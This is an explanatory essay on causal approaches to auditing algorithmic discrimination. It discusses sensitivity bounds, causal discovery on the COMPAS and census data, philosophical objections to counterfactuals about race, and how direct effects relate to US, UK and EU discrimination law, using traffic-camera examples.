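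In a study of US prison sentences for drug offences, an ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the robust model predicted similar lengths. The true effects are unknown, so the study shows how the method changes predictions but can't confirm that the result is fair. The bounds allow for hidden factors that link the attribute to the decision, the mediator or a recorded confounder. They omit the important case of hidden factors that link the mediator to the decision, such as rain, which affects both speeding and tickets.

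Software is making these ranges quicker to calculate. The survey *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes pretrained neural networks that output sensitivity bounds directly. The auditor still has to decide how much confounding to allow. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls this a conundrum because decision-makers value information about robustness, but getting it usually means judging directly how large a bias is plausible.

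### Using a known factor as a benchmark

One way to make that judgement is to compare the unrecorded factor with a recorded one. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) did this in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, where they audited who received Paxlovid, a drug for Covid-19. They tested whether patients of different races who would have died without the drug were equally likely to get it. Since nobody can tell which treated patients would otherwise have died, they estimated the risk of death without the drug from patients who fell ill before it existed.

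Knowing the risk can sometimes give useful bounds even without assuming a limit on confounding. If 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and 50 get the drug, at least 40 of the 50 must be among the 90. The treatment rate among those who need the drug is therefore between 44% and 56%. But if only one patient in 100 would die, that patient may or may not be among the 50, so the range is 0 to 100%. The Paxlovid audit had this problem because deaths from Covid-19 were rare.

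Byun and colleagues therefore considered patients with the same recorded traits and capped the ratio between the treatment rates of those who would die without treatment and those who would survive without it. With a cap of up to 1.11, the treatment rate for Black patients was definitely below the rate for White patients. It was definitely below the rate for Asian patients with a cap of up to 1.21. For comparison, they calculated that having diabetes changed a patient's predicted chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09.

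They conclude that the disparity is robust to a hidden factor as influential as diabetes. That is true, but 1.11 is barely above 1.09, so a slightly stronger factor could overturn the finding for the comparison with White patients. Cinelli and Hazlett also warn that such informal benchmarks can mislead, because hidden confounding can distort the apparent strength of the recorded factor. And the audit didn't measure a direct effect of race. Black patients could get the drug less often because they reach a doctor later, even if every doctor treats all patients alike.

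A road agency could try something similar by measuring how fast each group drives before it switches on a camera. But the method assumes the underlying risk stays the same, and drivers slow down when they know about a camera.

### Errors in the records themselves

An audit can also fail because the recorded facts are wrong or incomplete. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness. They looked for three problems: a recorded outcome that only stands in for the one of interest, people missing from the data, and other policies at the same organisation that affect the outcome. Every dataset had at least one, and about 60% had all three.

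One analysis of the Adult census data used a model trained to have equal error rates for two groups. If up to 5% of recorded outcomes could be wrong and up to 5% of people could be missing from the data, the largest possible difference in error rates reached its mathematical maximum. Comparing how often each group gets a positive decision was more robust, since that comparison doesn't use the true outcome.

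Traffic cameras are especially hard to audit because offences are rare. Queensland issued about one fine for every 1,800 assessments in 2024. If an auditor allowed for 5% of all verdicts to be wrong, the possible errors would outnumber the fines by 90 to 1. Such a general allowance would make any bound on error rates useless, so the auditor has to find out which kinds of mistake occur.

Stronger assumptions narrow the range, but Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic ones create a false sense of security. In one of their COMPAS tests, removing one arrow from the diagram turned a range for the rate of missed reoffenders into an exact figure. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others later, so that it is clear which assumption produces the result.

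### Retesting a verdict

In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) build a sensitivity analysis into a procedure for checking whether a company complies with discrimination rules. Before using a system, the company must publish its causal diagram and mark which paths from the attribute to the decision are acceptable, so that it can't choose a favorable one after someone complains. The auditor then calculates the share of decisions that would change if the attribute changed along the unacceptable paths only, and the system fails if that share is above 5%.

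Kareem and Çeliktaş tested this on 10,000 invented loan applicants, based on Palestinian banking statistics, with a deliberate penalty for one sex. The share of changed decisions was 43%. They then added a hidden yes-or-no confounder to the model at strengths of 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and recalculated the share each time. The lower end of the 95% interval never fell below about 21%, so the verdict did not change. On German Credit, a set of 1,000 real loan records, the share was 20.4%, and the lower end never fell below 17.2%.

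Publishing the verdict at several strengths is better than publishing it at one. But Kareem and Çeliktaş don't justify their range of 0 to 1.5, for example by comparing it with a known factor. Their scale also differs from Γ and from the ratio in the Paxlovid audit, so a value of 1.5 can't be compared across them. The main test was also fairly easy, because they had planted a large effect.

A wrong diagram distorted the result far more than the hidden confounder did. When Kareem and Çeliktaş left out the arrow from sex to the loan decision, the share fell from 43% to 1.2% and the system passed the audit. Adding an incorrect arrow only raised the share to 44.5%. An auditor who is unsure about an arrow should therefore usually keep it.

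### Bounds from a diagram learned from data

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim don't ask the auditor for a finished diagram or a limit on confounding. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. A causal discovery procedure called FCI uses the correlations in the data to find the diagrams that could have produced them. It allows for hidden common causes.
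2. The auditor removes diagrams that contradict what they already know, for example those in which a criminal record influences someone's age.
3. For each remaining diagram, the computer repeatedly draws a possible distribution of the hidden factors, along with rules for how each variable responds to them, all fitted to the data.
4. It calculates the effect in every draw and reports the range that contains the middle 95%.

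The recorded variables must have a limited number of possible values. The hidden factors can be of any kind, because Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number of hidden types can represent them. For four connected yes-or-no variables, 17 types are enough. Unlike the bounds from Schröder and colleagues, those from Rho and colleagues can allow for a hidden factor that links the mediator and the decision.

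In a simulation with 50,000 cases, the ranges contained the true effects. Rho and colleagues then reduced every variable to two values and applied the algorithm to the COMPAS risk scores. Black defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to get a score above 5.

| Attribute | Direct effect on the chance of a high score | Other findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race (Black, compared with all others) | Zero | Confounded effect of 23 to 28 points; indirect effect of zero |
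| Age (over 30, compared with under 30) | −23.5 to +0.1 points | Indirect effect of about −10 to +10 points |
| Sex (male, compared with female) | Zero | Indirect effect of −5.8 to +17.4 points |

The zeros for race in the table follow from the learned diagram rather than from measurement. The diagram contains no path of arrows from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects have to be zero and the whole gap has to be confounded. Plečko and Bareinboim's earlier analysis also used the Broward County records, but it assumed a diagram that allowed a direct arrow from race to the score, and it found a direct effect.

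Some of the ranges for age and sex are too wide to be useful. The range for the confounded effect of age is about 42 points wide in the paper's text and 58 in its summary table. Either way, it includes large effects in both directions. The indirect effect of sex could be negative, zero or strongly positive.

An effect outside even the narrower ranges could still be consistent with the records. The 95% describes the algorithm's draws, so it depends partly on how the algorithm chooses among explanations that fit the data equally well. Rho and colleagues mention that an auditor who wants the worst case can use the lowest and highest draws instead, which would widen the ranges.

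### Three diagrams from the same data

FCI is one of several discovery procedures, and they don't always give the same results. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on the same variables from the Adult census data and looked for paths leading to a high salary.

The PC procedure, which assumes that there are no hidden common causes, drew a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths, for example through marital status and working hours. GES, which searches for the diagram with the best statistical score, drew far fewer arrows. Its diagram had a direct path from sex to salary but no path from race. FCI drew only one complete path to salary from the four attributes examined, and that path started at marital status. It left the direction of other links undecided, so its result neither confirmed nor ruled out effects of sex, race and age.

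An auditor using PC would therefore have both direct and indirect effects of sex to measure. One using GES would report that race has no effect on salary, and one using FCI could conclude little about the effects of sex or race. They would reach these different results even if they all ran the software correctly. The data also omit factors such as inherited wealth and unequal access to education, which could link race and salary in ways that no procedure could recover from the recorded variables.

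Zanna and colleagues want auditors to attach a "Causal Card" to each finding, listing the diagrams they considered, what the data omit, and whether the finding is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved, which they accept as a proper audit result. They also distinguish between finding no path from race under one procedure and showing that race has no influence. This distinction can easily get lost when someone summarises the audit for a manager.

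In the second glare example, the ticket rate for speeding cars was 12 points higher for group 1 at every site, but the same for both groups overall. Discovery procedures generally assume that influences don't cancel out so exactly. Given only the speeds, groups and tickets, such a procedure would leave out the arrow from group to ticket, and an auditor who relied on its diagram would report a direct effect of zero.

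## Whether race or sex can be changed while all else stays the same

An audit for racial discrimination compares a driver with "the same driver, but of another race". Even with complete records and a correct diagram, it isn't obvious that this phrase describes anyone.

Statisticians raised one version of the problem decades ago with the slogan "no causation without manipulation", meaning that only things an experimenter could in principle change count as causes. Nobody can change a driver's race just before a traffic stop. If the driver had been born into another race, their schooling, job and route to work might also have been different.

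The legal scholar and sociologist Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this practical difficulty isn't the real problem. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up and gets a free newspaper and a $50,000 loan without ID. Murphy did change something about himself, and people treated him differently, but she doubts that he changed only his race.

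### The objection to the hiring audit

If Emily Walsh gets more calls than Lakisha Washington in a hiring audit, researchers typically attribute the difference to race, since the résumés were otherwise the same. Kohler-Hausmann's argument against this goes roughly as follows:

1. Race can be a cause in this sense only if someone could change it and leave the candidate otherwise the same.
2. Race is not just skin colour or ancestry. It is a social category that slavery, segregation and immigration law created, and that unequal schooling, housing and work help to maintain.
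3. Because of those inequalities, the other lines of a résumé mean different things for candidates of different races.
4. Two résumés with the same wording therefore don't describe one candidate in two races.
5. If the auditor could remove every such difference, only outward signs such as skin colour would remain, and a dislike of those signs alone would not be what makes racial discrimination wrong.

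Two résumés that differ only in the candidate's race may still not look equivalent to an employer. In a segregated city, for example, the employer may assume that the Black candidate's high school diploma comes from a worse school. The auditor could name the same mostly white school on both résumés, but the Black candidate would then be an unusual student there. An integrated school might itself be unusual in that city, and adding a test score instead would not fully solve the problem, because the score partly reflects the schooling that the auditor was trying to equalise.

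For the fifth step, Kohler-Hausmann compares race with freckles. An employer who rejects people with freckles is being irrational and unkind, but freckles don't affect where people live, what they earn or how the police treat them. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) makes the same point with names. Researchers compare Greg with Jamal rather than Katie with Claire because they already know what the first pair of names signifies.

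Kohler-Hausmann still thinks hiring audits can provide good evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that candidates with the credentials used in the audits deserve the same treatment whatever their race. But this is a moral judgement, and people don't always agree on such judgements. Suppose a man and a woman with identical résumés apply wearing identical skirts, and the employer rejects the man. Whether this is sex discrimination depends on what one thinks an employer may fairly expect men and women to wear.

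### Causes and parts

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the objection to causal diagrams in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). An arrow from sex to choice of department represents the two as separate things, with sex influencing the choice. The diagram also assumes modularity, meaning that one arrow can change without altering the others.

They use Catholicism to illustrate the difficulty. A causal diagram might have arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in the resurrection. But these are part of what Catholicism is, not separate effects of it. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, it would be odd to assume that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and had the same effects on everything else.

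They make a similar claim about the Berkeley admissions case. The social meaning of sex includes the view that mathematics is a male subject. An auditor who asks how the university would treat women if women and men applied to the same departments is asking about a society in which sex means something else. The answer may not show whether the university discriminates in our society.

This is a good reason to distrust predictions about a society without sex differences in education, but it is a weaker objection to an audit that alters one file at a time. Changing the name on one application doesn't change people's ideas about women and mathematics, so the auditor doesn't need to assume that those ideas would stay the same if society changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such individual changes are possible, but deny that they isolate sex from its social meaning.

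### Choosing what to hold fixed

Suppose police arrest Black people twice as often as white people for the same conduct. On average, a Black person with two prior arrests has then done the same things as a white person with one. Prosecutor A charges 40% of people with one prior arrest and 50% of people with two, regardless of race. Prosecutor B adjusts for the unequal policing by charging Black people with two prior arrests at the 40% rate.

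| What the audit holds fixed | Prosecutor A | Prosecutor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior arrests: two each | No gap | Black people charged 10 points less often |
| Past conduct: two arrests for the Black person, one for the white person | Black people charged 10 points more often | No gap |

Each prosecutor passes one audit and fails the other. The auditors could not settle which audit is right by collecting more data, because they disagree about what a prosecutor owes to people the police have treated unequally.

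In their charging study, Gaebler and colleagues found similar charging rates for Black and white people with similar files. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that concluding "little discrimination" from this finding requires assuming that equal files deserve equal treatment. Many people would accept that assumption, but it is a moral one that statistics can't establish.

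Few people would object to holding a driver's speed fixed in an audit of speeding fines, because the law makes speed decisive. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder for seatbelt cameras. In the earlier example of a hijab that hides a correctly worn belt, an auditor who held the belt's visibility fixed would find that the hijab had no effect on the fine. The auditor should instead hold fixed how the passenger is wearing the belt, because the law regulates that.

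### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

The best-known reply changes the perception of race instead of race itself. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose asking what a particular decision-maker would have done if they had perceived the person as another race. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner places the change at the moment the decision-maker first perceives the trait, so everything that happened earlier, including the candidate's education, stays the same.

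The question becomes much more definite if it concerns only the race or sex that a decision-maker perceives at the time of the decision. An experimenter can put a different name on a résumé without having to imagine a different childhood for the candidate. But the finding then covers only that decision-maker's conduct. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, apply the idea to software and point out the drawback of choosing a late moment for the change. The auditor can treat more of the candidate's file as already settled, but can't detect discrimination that shaped the file.

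In their 2024 paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that people don't perceive race separately from everything else. They cite psychological research in which people were more likely to interpret the same push as violent if the person pushing was Black. In another example, a prosecutor reads that two people, one white and one Black, were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. The shared location makes their files more alike in one respect, but only the white person seems out of place there.

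Greiner and Rubin's approach can accommodate much of this. If an employer thinks less of a diploma when Lakisha's name is above it, that lower opinion is part of the name's effect on the decision, and the auditor should count it. But the auditor can't claim that the employer saw two identical candidates.

The criticism does expose an inconsistency in some research. Black-sounding names can lead readers to assume that someone is poor. Researchers often add information about income to remove this assumption and then describe what remains as the whole effect of perceived race. If the assumption is part of perceiving race, they have removed some of the effect they set out to measure. They may have a good moral reason for this, but they need to state it.

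### A bundle of parts, or a set of signals

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose dividing race into elements such as name, dialect and neighbourhood. An experimenter can change some of these even though nobody can change race as a whole. A study then estimates the effect of one element, which describes most audits more modestly and accurately than saying they estimate the effect of race.

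Kohler-Hausmann objects that the separate elements of race get their effects from race as a whole. A name like Lakisha affects employers because of everything else that being Black means in the United States. In a society without those inequalities, the same name might have no effect.

Another objection, from the philosopher Naftali Weinberger's *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), is that the bundle view doesn't explain why experimenters choose particular names. In the best-known résumé audit, from 2004, the researchers needed names that would signal race. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because people in a survey didn't recognise them as Black names, although they were disproportionately common among Black Americans.

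Weinberger therefore describes the audit with three variables: the category C, the signal S and the outcome Y. The experimenter changes S from its normal value for one category to its normal value for the other and observes Y, but does not have to change C. Similarly, a dealer could find out how much authenticity adds to a painting's price by listing a genuine work as a forgery. The painting would stay genuine, and its authenticity would still be more than a label.

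This account of what the experiment does is convincing, and it doesn't require race to be biological or to consist only of its signals. Weinberger also points out that counterfactual tests are hard to do without, since a claim of racial discrimination looks weak if the employer would have treated the person the same way whatever their race.

Weinberger accepts that such tests can't settle every case. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. He would have kept his job if he had been a woman with the same husband, but lost it if he had been a woman in a same-sex marriage. Someone has to decide which comparison is relevant before any experiment can help.

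### From employers to cameras

These replies assume a decision-maker who perceives race. A speed camera does not, so there is no perceived race to change at that step. An auditor can still apply Greiner and Rubin's question to the officials who choose camera sites or read appeals.

The software behind a phone-detection camera processes pixels that show skin, but it need not represent race as a category. The auditor can name the decider (the software), the moment (when it processes the photograph) and the change (lighter or darker skin). The audit then measures the effect of skin tone in that image. This effect matters for racial equality because average skin tone differs between racial groups, but it is not the effect of everything that race means to a human reviewer.

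Social meanings can still get into the software without any racial label if, like Queensland's, it learns from reviewers' verdicts.

| Attribute | What the auditor changes | What may change with it | What the result measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paint colour | The paint, or its colour in the photograph | Very little, if the speed stays the same | The effect of the colour |
| Skin tone | The lightness of the skin in the photograph | Shadows and reflections, if the edit is poor | The effect of skin tone in that image |
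| Race | A name, a face, an address or some other signal | What a reader assumes about the person's life | The effect of that signal on that decision-maker |

Even a car's paint color, the clearest case, has some social meaning. A reviewer who thinks people in red sports cars are reckless might interpret an unclear photograph less generously.

Addresses are a harder case than paint or skin. In the earlier example of a model that learned from biased officials, changing the postcode on a letter changes the chance of a successful appeal by 16 percentage points. The gap between the groups is only 12.8 points because a tenth of each group lives in the other's postcode.

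Nobody perceived a driver's race in that example, so the effect of perceived race is zero. On the bundle view, the 16 points could be the effect of one element of race, if neighbourhood belongs in the bundle. On the signal view, the 12.8 points could be an effect of race through the address, only if race influences where people live. A number plate that shows where the owner registered the car raises the same problem. Weinberger sets aside such indirect proxies because they are more complicated than a name on a résumé.

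### Why a null result for one cue isn't enough

Suppose appeals software refuses 60% of letters that contain any sign that the driver belongs to group 1, and 40% of letters that contain none. A driver from group 1 has a name and an address that each signal the group.

| What the auditor changes | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60% |
| The name only | 60% |
| The address only | 60% |
| Both | 40% |

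An auditor who changed the cues one at a time would get two null results and miss a 20-point effect. On Weinberger's account, to detect such an effect the auditor has to change enough signals to cover every way the category could directly influence the decision.

A cue can also fail because the decision-maker doesn't recognise it, as with the names Maurice and Jerome. Even cues that work can have different effects. Rahmattalabi and Xiang note that the 2004 résumé audit would have produced a different result if the researchers had changed applicants' ZIP codes instead of their names. If an auditor combines several cues as "race", the estimate is an average over different treatments.

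Vohra and Ravikiran's null results for names don't show how the same language models would respond to a dialect or an address.

### When counterfactual fairness condemns a fair decision

A separate objection is that a fair decision need not always pass the test, even if the counterfactual makes sense. This objection concerns counterfactual fairness, the broad criterion under which changing an attribute also changes everything that follows from it.

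Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, imagines a transport department that uses a measurement of applicants' driving ability to predict their accident rates before issuing driving licences. A severe visual impairment is a disability, and so a protected attribute, but it also makes people worse at driving. An applicant with such an impairment would have had a lower predicted accident rate without it. The department therefore violates counterfactual fairness, even though taking driving ability into account seems fair.

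Beigang's alternative, causal relevance fairness, allows an attribute to affect a prediction as much as it affects the outcome itself:

Effect of the attribute on the prediction ≤ effect of the attribute on the real outcome

Suppose the impairment raises an applicant's chance of an accident by 20 percentage points. A model that raises the predicted chance by 15 or 20 points passes, while one that raises it by 35 fails. If the attribute has no effect on the outcome, the new criterion, like the old one, does not allow it to affect the prediction.

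The formula needs some adjustment when both groups have a claim to protection. Suppose being male raises the chance of an accident by 3 points, and a model ignores sex, so that sex has an effect of 0 on its predictions. The model passes for men because 0 is less than 3. It fails for women because the effect of being female on the chance of an accident is −3, and 0 is greater than −3. Yet Beigang regards ignoring a relevant attribute as generally permissible.

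More seriously, the real outcome may itself result from injustice. Beigang argues that ethnicity doesn't cause crime, because differences in crime rates disappear after adjustment for socioeconomic factors. But if discrimination makes people poorer and poverty leads to crime, the adjustment only removes an indirect effect. Beigang's formula counts indirect effects, so it could permit a higher predicted risk for people whom discrimination has made poor.

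An audit for direct effects avoids the original objection. It holds driving ability fixed, so the impairment makes no difference to the department's prediction and the department passes.

*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) proposes looking at mistakes instead. Its criterion, developed for criminal trials, is that a protected characteristic should not cause people to face a different risk of a wrong decision. An accurate speed camera would pass even if being male made people drive faster, because the extra tickets would all be correct. A seatbelt reviewer who fines passengers whenever a hijab hides the belt would fail, because passengers who were wearing their belts would be fined wrongly.

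Di Bello and colleagues add that equalising the risks may require a decision-maker to use the protected characteristic explicitly. For example, an agency could tell reviewers not to issue a fine when religious clothing hides the belt. That would prevent those wrongful fines, but reviewers would miss some passengers who were wearing the belt under the arm, so the risk of the opposite mistake would be unequal.

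## What a direct effect proves in discrimination law

Courts routinely compare people with hypothetical versions of themselves, although philosophers dispute what such comparisons mean. A court decides whether conduct counts as direct or indirect discrimination, rather than ruling on an effect in percentage points. These legal categories only roughly match the direct and indirect effects.

Treating someone worse because of a protected attribute is called disparate treatment in the United States and direct discrimination in the UK and the EU. Applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a group at a disadvantage, without a good enough reason, is called disparate impact or indirect discrimination.

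The founding American case on disparate impact is Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the work well, and both excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company.

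| | Disparate treatment (US) | Direct discrimination (UK, EU) | Disparate impact or indirect discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closest causal effect | Direct effect | Direct effect, plus effects through some proxies | Indirect effect, and sometimes confounded effect |
| Is intent necessary? | Yes, or an explicit classification | No | Traditionally no |
| Can a good reason excuse it? | Sometimes | Almost never | Yes |

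The last column includes confounded effects because the legal test is the rule's effect on a group, not the attribute's effect on a person. In Zhang and Bareinboim's imaginary company, which hires only people with higher education, religion has no effect on hiring. The rule still puts believers at a disadvantage, because in this example education makes people less religious. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, note that a UK claimant doesn't have to prove why a rule disadvantages the group, so the company might have to justify its rule. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, say that confounded effects shouldn't count as discrimination, but this oversimplifies the law.

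### The but-for test

The usual test for "because of" is whether the decision would have been different but for the attribute. Judea Pearl's 2001 paper on natural effects cites Carson v. Bethlehem Steel (1996), in which a US appeals court said the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same. This is very close to the definition of a direct effect, since keeping everything else the same includes keeping the mediators the same.

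In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the US Supreme Court applied the but-for test to employers who fired people for being gay or transgender. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, his sex is a but-for cause. For American employment law, the ruling settles the earlier puzzle about a man fired for being married to a man. The majority compared him with a woman who has a husband, not with a woman who has a wife. The dissenting justices thought such an employer was reacting to sexual orientation rather than sex.

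The Court also pointed out that an event can have several but-for causes. Its example was a collision that happened because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal. Similarly, a ticket might depend on both a driver's phone use and skin colour. Skin colour can be a but-for cause even if the driver is guilty, although a court might still uphold a correct fine.

Bostock also matters for averages because the Court said that the statute protects individuals. An employer who fires a woman for being too masculine can't defend itself by also firing a man for being too feminine. A natural direct effect of zero is therefore no defence if it averages effects that cancel out, as in the imaginary startup that favoured young men and older women.

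### Intent and justification

American law usually requires intent as well as a direct effect, which makes software hard to challenge. Suppose an auditor edits stored photographs and shows that darker skin causes a camera to raise more false alarms. That is a direct effect of skin tone, but it may be that nobody at the agency or the vendor wanted it or knew about it.

Under Washington v. Davis (1976), a constitutional challenge to a government camera would need proof of a discriminatory purpose. Knowledge of the harm isn't enough, because Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979) requires proof that the government chose a policy at least partly because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. If an agency reads the audit and keeps the camera unchanged, a claimant has better evidence than if the agency had never checked for harm, but even that may not prove purpose. The claimant's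 case would be much easier if the software took the driver's race as an input, because that is an explicit racial classification.

UK law doesn't require a hostile motive for direct discrimination, as Sargeant and Magnusson explain, and it generally accepts no justification. Using a protected attribute can be unlawful even if the attribute is a good predictor. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice stopped insurers from using sex to set premiums, although sex helps to predict claims. There are some statutory exceptions, such as the use of age to price financial risk.

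Indirect discrimination is lawful if the rule that causes it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An agency that places cameras by crash statistics could use this defence if one group drove past the cameras more often. It would need to show that the sites served road safety and that no alternative that did less harm would have worked about as well.

A camera's mistakes are harder to justify than its correct tickets. Sargeant and Magnusson distinguish real differences between groups from differences in a model's errors, and propose a standard called conditional estimation parity:

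Average error, given legitimate features and group = average error, given legitimate features alone

Suppose men hold phones more often than women do. A camera that detects this accurately meets the standard. If it wrongly flags 2% of innocent men and 1% of innocent women, it probably doesn't, because men's higher rate of offending can't explain the higher error rate among innocent men. The standard is a proposal, and no court has to apply it. It is difficult to check because the auditor must know the true answer in each case.

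### When a proxy makes a system directly discriminatory

Two British cases show why direct discrimination differs from a direct effect. In James v Eastleigh (1990), a council gave free entry to its swimming pool to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age did not. In B v A, a manager dismissed a female employee after their romantic relationship ended, and she argued that she would have kept her job if she had been a man.

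The causal diagrams for the two cases have the same shape. In the swimming pool case, sex influences whether someone has reached pension age, which influences the price. In the dismissal case, sex influenced whether the employee had a relationship with the manager, which influenced her dismissal. With the mediator held fixed, the direct effect of sex is zero in both cases. Yet the pool's policy was direct discrimination. The dismissal was not, because the tribunal found that the reason for it was the breakdown of the relationship and that the employee's sex was only background.

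Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, offer a way to tell such cases apart. They argue that a claimant relying on a proxy has to show two things:

- **Proxy capacity:** the criterion has an "inextricable link" to the protected attribute, as pension age had to sex.
- **Proxy use:** the system actually used the criterion, and this had a significant influence on the person's worse treatment. It doesn't have to be the only cause, or even the main one.

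UK courts require an "exact correspondence" for the link, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute. The criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The pool's policy met this test because it harmed only men, though not all men.

The EU's Court of Justice is less strict. In the WABE case (2021), it held that a workplace ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination on grounds of religion, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be. The narrower ban especially affects members of religions that require a head covering, but it would also affect someone wearing a large political badge, so the people affected are not exactly the members of those religions.

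The reviewers fine a passenger whenever a hijab hides a correctly worn belt. The hijab directly affects the fine, but a bulky coat or a scarf worn for warmth could also hide a belt, so a UK court would probably treat a rule against hidden belts as indirect discrimination and let the agency try to justify it. A rule aimed at head coverings would be much closer to direct discrimination.

The postcode in the earlier appeals example would probably also fail the exact-correspondence test, because a tenth of the people in each postcode belonged to the other group and the model treated them the same as their neighbours. The agency would then have to explain why a postcode is a fair reason to refuse an appeal, which seems difficult.

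Statistics can help an auditor find possible proxies. In the Adult census data, Weerts and colleagues found that 19,715 of the 19,716 people recorded as "husband" were men. They also found that all 23 people from Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but they doubt that a court would accept Laos as a proxy for race. The group is small, and the Court of Justice has said that a country of birth doesn't by itself establish someone's ethnic origin, whereas the word "husband" is defined by sex.

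Features that look harmless individually can also form a proxy together. If a school used to admit only boys but now admits girls too, knowing that someone attended it doesn't reveal their sex, but also knowing that they are over a certain age does. Courts haven't yet settled how complicated such a combination can be and still count as a proxy.

For a phone-detection camera, the possible proxy is a pattern of pixels. The software could probably infer a driver's skin colour from a photograph, but this doesn't show that it uses skin colour to find phones. A map of the pixels that most influence the result doesn't show this either, because the pixels around a hand also contain its shape and the phone. Weerts and colleagues conclude that the auditor needs pictures that differ only in skin colour, which careful photo editing is meant to produce.

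### One driver's ticket

An average direct effect shows that the attribute changes some decisions, but not which ones. In the earlier example, the camera tickets 90 of every 100 speeding red cars and would ticket 80 of them if they were grey. At least 10 of the 90 tickets therefore depend on the colour. As many as 20 do if the 10 red cars that were not ticketed would all have been ticketed if grey. The chance that a particular ticket depends on the colour is therefore between 11% and 22%.

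Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so the driver would lose on this evidence alone. The minimum share of tickets that depend on the attribute is:

Minimum share = 1 − 1 / ratio of ticket rates

This formula guarantees a share of more than half only when the ratio is above 2. In Florida, minority Lyft drivers were 24% to 33% more likely than white drivers to get a ticket at the same speed. Even if the whole difference was a direct effect of race, the formula guarantees only that 19% to 25% of the minority drivers' tickets depended on race. The true share could be much higher, because any tickets that race prevented would offset some of those it caused in the average.

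A large odds ratio may not prove discrimination if the law also requires intent. In McCleskey v. Kemp (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases, which found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The US Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but rejected the claim, because McCleskey hadn't shown that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose.

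A driver ticketed by software can get better evidence by having an expert rerun the software on the photograph that led to the ticket. Weerts and colleagues suggest that anyone who suspects direct discrimination can test for it by changing the proxy in their own case and seeing whether the decision changes. The expert would need the original photograph, the software version in use that day, and its threshold, and would also have to run control edits like those described earlier.

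If the software doesn't flag the edited photograph, no reviewer would have seen it and there would have been no fine. The driver has then shown but-for causation without any evidence about the reviewers. If the software flags both versions, the driver has to show that a reviewer would have decided differently. But the same reviewer can't judge the photograph afresh, and a randomised test of reviewers gives only another average.

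In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) propose building the individual standard into regulation. A regulator would decide which features a bank may use despite their correlation with a protected attribute, much as a court decides what counts as a business necessity. With those features held fixed, changing the protected attribute must not change the decision on any applicant, even if approval rates are equal.

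Sargeant and Magnusson discuss a case of this kind decided by a tribunal in Finland. A bank refused a man credit for online purchases because of a score based largely on sex, first language, age and place of residence. The bank gave points according to how common bad credit records were in each group, and didn't ask about his income. According to the tribunal, he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language. The tribunal banned the practice and threatened the bank with a fine. The bank's scoring rule was explicit, so nobody had to infer his result from an average.

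### Comparing software with the people it replaced

A court might also want to know whether the software made discrimination worse. Binkyte and colleagues propose comparing the attribute's total effect on the software's decisions with its total effect on earlier human decisions. The total effect includes any effect through mediators. If the two total effects are equal, the software has replicated the human disparity. The software can also amplify, reduce, reverse or remove the disparity, or create a new one.

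In a simulated hiring example, being liberal has a direct effect of −11.7 percentage points on an applicant's chance of being hired. But liberals do more community service, which helps them get hired, and the total effect on the human decisions is +2.7 points.

| Simulated software | Total effect of being liberal | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the human decisions | +2.7 points | Replication |
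| Relies mainly on where applicants live | −8.4 points | Reversal |
| Deliberately biased | −21.9 points | Reversal |
| Relies mainly on community service | +8.1 points | Amplification |

An advantage of the comparison is that it doesn't require access to the software's code. In Pickett, an American criminal case about DNA-matching software, experts testified that reverse-engineering the program could take up to eight and a half years.

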